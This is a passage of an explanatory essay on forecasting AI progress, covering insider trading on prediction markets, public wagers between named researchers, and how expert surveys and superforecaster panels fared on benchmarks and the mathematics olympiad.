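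The ban on a source's own staff is meant to stop them from changing the result, which is a more serious danger than early knowledge. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which used a research institute's map as its source. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured, and the contract resolved Yes. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. Someone with access to an AI leaderboard could similarly change a market's result by altering a single score.

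### Does insider trading make prices better?

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, which is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of release by Friday. One trader in ten knows the answer, and the others buy or sell Yes at random. If the release is coming, 55 out of 100 traders will buy (10 insiders and half of the other 90). If it is not, only 45 will. One purchase therefore raises the estimated chance of release to 55%, and five more purchases than sales would raise it to 73%. People can get this information from the price without betting.

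Other traders pay for insider trading. A market maker who sells Yes at 50 cents would lose money on average, because the contracts people buy are worth 55. To break even, the market maker has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. An ordinary trader then loses an average of 5 cents per contract, almost three times Kalshi's general fee at that price. In the Google case, prosecutors stress that the people on the other side of the trades did not know what Spagnuolo knew, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026).

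Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Google case gives his argument some support, although exposure deters insiders only after other people have lost money. The account behind those trades was anonymous, and Astral Codex Ten thought nobody had a good way to identify its owner, but prosecutors named a suspect within months.

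The argument that insider trading makes prices more accurate is right about a single trade but weaker for a market as a whole. Insiders make more money if they buy quietly and keep the price low, so much of their information may reach the price only shortly before the announcement. Most people gain little from knowing a model's release date two days early. Insider trading also widens spreads, which drives away traders who have no inside information but are willing to do research. Their research would make the price informative months ahead, when even the laboratories don't know the answer.

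## Public wagers between named people

People who make public wagers put their names to a forecast, so everyone can see later who was right. On Polymarket, by contrast, an insider can trade through an anonymous account. Public wagers also don't need an exchange to list the question, and they can cover events many years away.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and another opponent that AI would soon cause an economic boom. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 and Moll's staked $240,000.

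Someone who risks $*a* to win $*b* expects to profit only if their chance of winning is above the implied probability, *a*/(*a* + *b*). MacAskill's side therefore needs the chance of a boom to be above 60/(60 + 240), or 20%, and Moll's side needs it to be below 20%.

A bet can be worth taking even when the bettor expects to lose. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet in 2022 against rapid AI progress by 2030. Barnett wrote that he would probably lose, but they were risking $500 to win $1,500, so a 25% chance of winning was enough to break even.

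### Why a wager reveals less than a price

A market price can change whenever somebody with a new opinion trades. The stakes of a wager imply only a range for each bettor's probability estimate. Moll could have accepted the same terms whether he thought the chance of a boom was 19% or 0.1%.

A bet can put very loose limits on what the bettors believe. In December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would master at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 that it would not, and Brundage staked $20,000 that it would. At those stakes, the bet is good for Brundage if AI's chance of success is above about 91%, while Marcus needs only about a 9% chance that AI falls short. After publishing the terms, Marcus and Brundage added a warning to *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that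 readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The probability implied by a bet also depends on when each side pays. Someone who expects AI to destroy the world has no use for winnings afterwards, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance. According to Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky received $100 and must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If money earned nothing above inflation, the bet would be fair at a 50% chance of doom. If the two men could earn 4% a year above inflation, $200 in 2030 would be worth only $120 in 2017, and the bet would be fair at a 17% chance of doom (1 − 100/120).

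Bettors can stake shares instead of cash to avoid giving up investment returns during a long wager. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on Caplan's blog, describes a wager between Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use will jump 30% above its previous peak in a single year by 2043. Barnett staked $1,000 worth of a stock-market fund and Sanders $4,000 worth, both at 2023 prices. The loser pays whatever the staked shares are worth at the end.

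Reputation often matters more than the money. MacAskill and Moll put nothing in escrow and rely on each other's honour. One person who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, and said the sum would hardly affect his life. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility.

These motives change which bets are worth taking. Suppose someone bets $500 at even odds, but also values the publicity from winning at $5,000 and would pay $2,000 to avoid the embarrassment of losing. They are risking $2,500 to gain $5,500, and should accept if they think their chance of winning is above 31%. An observer who looked only at the cash would conclude that they thought their chance was above 50%.

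A wager also requires a disagreement. If every expert gave a milestone a 95% chance, a survey would show 95%, but nobody would bet against it at even odds. Even people who disagree deeply may have trouble finding a question both will bet on, which is how Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano ended up betting on a mathematics competition.

### One bit of credit: Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how AI would develop, and looked for a disagreement that events would settle soon. Yudkowsky named several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Yudkowsky could hardly collect on a bet like that until the end was near. They could agree on the International Mathematical Olympiad as a subject for a bet, although Christiano thought the result would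 be little evidence about their deeper disagreements.

Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then reviewed past problems and medal cutoffs and noticed that four complete solutions out of six were sometimes enough. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had just heard that Metaculus forecasters gave about 8% for a similar challenge, and said his own estimate was at least 16%.

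Christiano published the terms in February 2022:

- An AI built before the contest had to reach gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the students' time limits. Christiano's probability was under 8% and Yudkowsky's over 16%.
- Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those olympiads. This usually meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.
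- A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, since Christiano considered those much more likely.

No money was at stake. If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit here is a unit for comparing two forecasts: take the probability each person gave to what happened, divide one by the other, and take the logarithm to base 2. For a gold, this gives

log₂(0.16/0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1.

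A forecaster who gave twice the probability to what happened therefore scores one bit higher, and one who gave four times the probability scores two bits higher. These bits are the difference between the two log scores, using base 2 instead of natural logarithms. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as the other man, at least on this kind of question.

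If no AI reached gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men expected that outcome. Yudkowsky was in effect risking 0.13 bits to win 1, so the formula for money bets gives an implied probability of 0.13/1.13, or about 12%, which lies between their two forecasts.

Christiano did not want people to apply these numbers mechanically. He first wrote that a gold medal should double the weight people give Yudkowsky's views relative to his own, but moved this to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither man had spent much time on the question. The commenter suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% instead.

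Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the largest technological revolutions. His statement is more informative than the wager itself because it connects a result in mathematics to what they were really arguing about.

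In July 2025 two AI models reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano accepted that he had lost, which also settled the Manifold market based on the wager. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen. Neither model solved problem 6, which counted as the hardest that year under his rule. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it took days, and problem 3 counted as the hardest that year.

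Christiano deserves some credit for his forecast on the hardest problem, but probably not much. Yudkowsky never gave a number for it. If Yudkowsky had said 20%, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.96/0.80), or about a quarter of a bit. Epoch AI described an unusual mix of problems, with five within reach and one far harder, and this mix helped each man with one of the two forecasts. Of the 630 students, 569 scored no points on the hardest problem, according to the figures in Willison. With a more typical set of problems, AI might have missed gold but solved the hardest one.

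Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, with a Brier score of 0.71 against 0.85, but both were far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. In 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, based on little more than intuition. That forecast scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's, but it is almost forgotten because nobody had bet against it.

### $500 on an olympiad gold

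A second olympiad wager did involve money. LessWrong user azsantosk (2023) announced it on 11 May 2023 in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, having agreed the bet with Michael Vassar over Twitter. They took their conditions from a Metaculus question but dropped its open-source condition. The question required a gold-level score on the most recent olympiad, so that an AI could not win by practising on published solutions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if they could not. The post gives no odds, so readers cannot infer a probability from the $500.

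The July 2025 scores appear to satisfy these conditions. "By 2026" could mean before 2026 or up to the 2026 olympiad, but azsantosk wins on either reading. A commenter posted news of OpenAI's gold under the announcement the same day. The discussion there has no record of a concession or payment from Vassar, so it is unclear whether the bet was settled.

Vassar asked how azsantosk would react to losing. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a clear failure would have meant that superintelligence was further away and that AI lacked good ways to search through possible proofs. The bet was meant to make people commit to a view so that they would notice if they were surprised. Several readers disputed that gold would be such a significant sign. One expected AI to master mathematics soon, because computers can check proofs, which lets an AI learn from its own attempts,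 but thought this would show little about its other abilities. Another thought azsantosk would win but had backed out of a similar bet.

### Exams, images and the Turing test

Barnett and Besiroglu made their 2022 offer in reply to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. The list included an olympiad gold medal, a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, a training run costing $1 billion, and a robot that could reliably load and unload dishes. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

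Critics pointed out that these terms did not test the claim. Someone who gives it a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that breaks even only at 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. That argument is reasonable for the exam-style tests, but less so for the dishwashing robot, since an AI could be dangerous without being able to control a robot.

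The bet went badly for Barnett and Besiroglu long before either deadline. After a new model did well on MATH, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many of them needed only routine calculation. He also noticed that the spending milestone would be reached in time if existing trends continued. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. By then Barnett was shocked at how poor most of the predictions were, though he still stood by the prediction about dishes.

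Barnett had already taken the other side in a bet with Caplan. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored a D on his labour economics exam, and argued that at least 95% of new technologies fail to live up to their promises. They each staked $500 in January 2023. Caplan will give an AI his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the answers himself, but Barnett can ask another economist to exclude an unfair exam.

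Three months later, GPT-4 took the original exam and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The model might have seen the exam in training, but it also got an A on a new midterm that autumn, scoring 74 out of 90, according to Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. In February 2025, Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to the list of related markets on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

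Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that an AI model would be able to draw the details of a complicated request correctly by June 2025. In June 2022, image generators could match the mood of a request but mixed up its details, and Vitor thought that fixing this would take something close to human-level AI. According to Surge AI, which organises human evaluation of AI, the model had to draw at least three of five complicated scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each. One was a stained-glass design set in a library, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder.

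Alexander claimed victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but an independent evaluation found the pictures inadequate. Newer models failed again in January 2024. Alexander (2025) concluded in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT 4o had passed in June 2025, as the three-year bet reached its deadline. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had met the terms but denied that five pictures settled whether AI understands how parts form a whole.

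Marcus's own bet with Brundage has broader terms. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. An AI that fails at those three can complete at most seven tasks, too few for Brundage to win. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% he needs to break even, though that forecast is now almost two years old.

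The oldest of these wagers is *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), in which the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 at stake will go to a charity chosen by the winner. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules, because fooling somebody in a casual chat would not be enough to pass.

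Forecasters favour Kurzweil, but by different margins. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance in July 2025. The market resolves Yes only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won. Metaculus users gave an estimate of 85% in 2025 on a similar question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Some of the remaining doubt may be about whether anyone will run the full test in time.

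| Faster side v. slower side | What AI must do, and by when | Stakes, faster side first | Implied chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 0.13 bits v. 1 bit | 12% | Yudkowsky won |
| azsantosk v. Vassar | Olympiad gold by 2026 | $500, odds not given | | Conditions apparently met, payment unclear |
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Slower side conceded in 2023 |
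| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same by 1 January 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | Slower side conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander v. Vitor | Three of five pictures by June 2025 | $100 | 50% if stakes were equal | Alexander won |
| Barnett v. Caplan | A on five of six exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Open, Barnett favoured |
| Brundage v. Marcus | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 91% | Open |
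| Kurzweil v. Kapor | Pass the Turing test by 2029 | $20,000 in total | 50% if stakes were equal | Open, Kurzweil favoured |
| MacAskill and others v. Moll and Ho | 15% growth in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | Open |

### Did the side expecting faster progress win more often?

The side expecting faster progress has won, or appears to have won, every wager in the table that is no longer open. A bet against the AI industry also appears to have lost. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which required revenues to collapse at two of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Early in 2026 a commenter calculated that the companies had already earned too much for that to happen, and Abramovitch agreed and asked for his money (Remmelt and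 Abramovitch, 2025).

Whether such a streak is surprising depends on the odds. If the faster side had a 12% chance of winning the olympiad wager and a 50% chance each on the 2026 milestones and Alexander's pictures, and the outcomes were unrelated, it would win all three only 3% of the time. But the same advances in language models contributed to all three outcomes, so the chance could be as high as 12%. A single result, the olympiad gold, decided the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager, apparently decided the Vassar wager, and was one of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones. The streak is therefore evidence that the sceptics underestimated AI, but much weaker evidence than it would seem from counting wins.

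The count also favours the faster side because its wins tend to come earlier. Someone who bets that AI will do something by a deadline wins as soon as it happens, while the opponent usually has to wait for the deadline. For example, if AI has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of ten five-year bets, each side will eventually win five on average. But if the successes are spread evenly over the five years, after three years the faster side will have won three on average and the slower side none.

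One remedy is to count only bets whose deadlines have passed. That leaves the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager and the bets on Alexander's pictures and the 2026 milestones. The side that predicted faster progress won all three, so early settlement does not explain all of its wins. But three related outcomes are too few to estimate how often that side wins.

Bets on human extinction have the opposite bias, because a list of settled bets can include only the pessimists' losses. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record a win for Yudkowsky or for Greg Colbourn, who took the pessimistic side in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. That bet runs to the end of 2027.

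Offers that nobody accepted are also missing from the record, and sceptics would have won some of them. Fortune published an offer from Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (2022), but Musk did not accept it. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus again offered to bet against him, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. If Musk had accepted, Marcus would probably have won what would be the most famous AI wager. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay roughly normal until February 2029, according to Kling's *AI and the Economy*.

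Believers in fast progress can pass up good bets too. Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted his 2022 offer, given how poor his predictions turned out. One commenter wondered whether the forum's many believers in rapid progress really held the views they expressed. Barnett's explanation was that few people had examined the benchmarks closely enough to see how easy they were.

The deadline can also decide who wins. Alexander needed almost all of his three years, but Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that he would win in 2023. The question resolved No, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.81. If Alexander's deadline had been the end of 2023, the sceptics would have won with the same technical progress.

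A personal betting record is hard to interpret because bettors choose their bets. Caplan had won all 20 of his settled public bets when he argued on Econlib that a long winning streak almost certainly reflects superior knowledge and judgement, and he later reached 21. If each bet had been a coin toss, his chance of winning all 21 would have been about one in two million. But if he accepted only bets that he had a 97% chance of winning, he would win all 21 more than half the time. A reader of Caplan (2016) similarly argued that someone who wins every bet has probably turned down many others that he could have won.

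Finding people who will offer good odds on near-certainties takes skill. But Caplan's streak came mostly from bets on subjects such as politics and economics, where his rule that things usually change less than people expect had worked well. He applied the same rule to AI in the exam bet, and within three months he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

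## What expert surveys and superforecaster panels predicted

Forecasting panels answer questions written by the organisers, so their members have less choice than Caplan, who could turn down any bet he disliked. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Manifold's market on the olympiad opened at 58% that year.

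### The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts on advanced AI with the institute, reverses these two numbers.) The experts typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The superforecasters had strong records in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, which asked about near-term events. Scoring forecasts this way does identify unusually good forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015, in which the best forecasters did substantially better than simple baselines. But someone can be very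 good at predicting elections and treaties without knowing much about machine learning.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then debated the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. They rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of this process hardly changed either group's views on the long-run threats to humanity.

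The results for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| What AI achieved | Chance from superforecasters | Chance from domain experts |
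|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these percentages presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. If so, not all of the forecasts were failures, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a quarter of results land in the top quarter of their range. The QuALITY result was near the middle of the experts' range, MATH and MMLU were mild surprises, and only the olympiad was a big surprise.

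The superforecasters' errors are harder to excuse, because they gave less than 10% to three of the four outcomes. A calibrated forecaster would do this badly only about 0.4% of the time if the questions were unrelated, but could do so up to 10% of the time if the same advances decided all of them, which is closer to the truth.

Participants forecast the year in which AI would win olympiad gold, so the 2.3% and 8.6% are presumably the probabilities of a win by 2025 implied by their forecasts. On another XPT question, about the arrival of an advanced AI system, participants named the years by which they saw a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance. If the olympiad question had the same format, 2.3% is below the lowest probability for which they had to name a year, so it depends on how the institute extended the curve. The same beliefs might have produced 1% or 4%. The forecast would still be poor, but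 its log score would change quite a bit.

The 8.6% may also come from very few people. Only nine domain experts answered the question about an advanced AI system, and five answered one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. About 30 superforecasters answered each. With nine people, the median can move a lot if two change their answers. But 8.6% is close to Christiano's 8% from earlier that year, so it was not an odd estimate for informed people to hold.

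Each team also wrote down its main arguments. People who expected AGI early pointed to the language and image models of the previous year or two, while people who expected it late pointed to about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions by researchers. Hadshar quotes one team's admission that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". So the participants knew the argument that would have improved their forecasts, but most gave it too little weight.

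Debate did not always improve the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra called this a massive underestimate on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's report commented that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

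### Why the experts were not better overall

The experts did better on the AI questions in the table, but they and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy across all 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. On those 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

The climate technology results explain some of this. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

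Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field. If so, the experts' higher forecast for the olympiad may reflect general confidence in AI more than insight into how a model would come to write proofs. Both explanations lead to higher forecasts, so the four AI questions can't separate them.

The institute also put questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This result doesn't establish how well retail markets predict, because traders, unlike survey respondents, choose their questions and lose money or mana when they are wrong.

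Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this was enough to slightly beat the no-change rule, but the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

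That finding is less useful for the olympiad because in 2022 AI had no official olympiad scores from which to extrapolate a trend. Anyone forecasting a gold medal had to judge how progress on easier problems would carry over to full written proofs.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so a good short-term record doesn't seem to identify the people with the right long-term views either. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including the one on Bostrom and AGI, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%.

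### An earlier warning from MATH

XPT participants could have known that forecasters were underestimating AI in mathematics, because a contest had shown it as the tournament was starting. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

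| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

AI scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. AI had scored 6.9% on MATH the year before.

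Specialists had expected even less progress. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the Hypermind forecast of 52% on MATH by June 2025 was much faster than he would have guessed. At his request, his doctoral student Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's olympiad gold, forecast a best MATH score of 30% for July 2025. Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed 30% within a year, and by 2025 leading models were scoring above 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset.

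The 2022 forecast of 12.7% was far too low only because Google published its Minerva result on 30 June, the day the forecasts resolved. Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had published a day later. Forecasters could hardly have predicted the date, but 12.7% with a narrow range was still a poor forecast. The range should be wide when a benchmark is new and few people have tried to improve on it, because one paper can change the score enormously.

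Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just careless. The prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. So he paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The score of 50.3%, which AI had reached four years early, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so better pay and software didn't remove the problem.

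Some forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile, so neither result was a surprise. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed again on MMLU, for which their median forecast the previous summer was around 72.5%.

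Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus above the XPT's experts, and the experts above the XPT's superforecasters. The XPT groups had forecast scores for 2024 but not 2023, so he judged them partly by comparing their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. The institute's later results support his order for those two groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats his full ranking, which comes from only two benchmarks. Its recommendation to hold regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away is better supported.

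Later forecasters could learn from the first miss, which probably matters more than who they were. Those who opened Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* could read at the top that the 2022 score had landed well outside the earlier forecasters' range. In the XPT, superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many had missed Minerva. They raised that estimate considerably by the final round. One participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

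Metaculus users overestimated AI performance on QuALITY, a benchmark where the XPT's panels underestimated it, though the XPT may have used a different version of the test. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (elifland, 2022) shows that Metaculus users predicted a best score of 80.6 on the hard part of the test by January 2025, on a scale that penalises wrong guesses. The actual best score was 69.7. Only 36 people took part in the forecast.

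### What AI researchers said in surveys

Wei's forecast was one student's guess, and machine learning researchers seldom publish their own. The broadest record of their expectations comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys them on when AI will reach a long list of milestones. Katja Grace led the first survey in 2016 and a second in mid-2022.

The surveys' contest question was about the Putnam, a competition for university students in the United States and Canada, not the olympiad. In 2016, respondents typically expected AI to take decades to match the best Putnam entrants. That is harder than winning an olympiad gold, but two AI systems had perfect scores at the olympiad in July 2026, so "decades" now looks much too long.

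*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, cites as a reason for doubt a long-term study in which political experts predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. The XPT's participants had a similar result several years later. In support of the researchers' forecasts, the paper notes that progress in many technologies is quite regular over long periods, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats a random individual's. It also found large differences between the forecasts of Asian and North American respondents, so a survey's median depends a good deal on who replies.

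The 2016 answers were reasonably accurate overall. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress by 2023 had been slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. The 2022 answers were less accurate, even though much less time had passed. A few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers still thought AI would take years to write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert, but it could do both within months.

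This pattern counts against the idea that experts need only a shorter horizon to forecast well, because the researchers in 2022 were forecasting things that were about to happen. Many of them may have worked in other parts of the field and not used the latest language models, or they may have answered a long questionnaire quickly. Steinhardt similarly contrasted the low expectations he heard from colleagues in conversation with the better forecasts experts made in the XPT, where they had to give exact probabilities and could be rewarded for accuracy.

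### 421 volunteers and the year 2025

A group with little formal standing made much better forecasts at the end of 2024. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers to forecast what would happen by 31 December 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and all questions were optional. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. A public leaderboard ranked the forecasters afterwards, so those who shared their names had some reputation at stake.

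According to Epoch AI, the organisers recruited respondents mostly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those (about 58% of all respondents) had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

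The survey gave the current value for each question. The last column below covers respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks in machine learning) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
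| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

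On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The revenue figure is the latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve.

These forecasts are good by the standards of 2022. The benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, and the ranges contained the result about 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. However, only a minority of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a best known score of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

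The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and o3 passed it within weeks. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. About a third of the forecasters on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and two-thirds after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and the combined median happened to be 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been another underestimate of AI progress.

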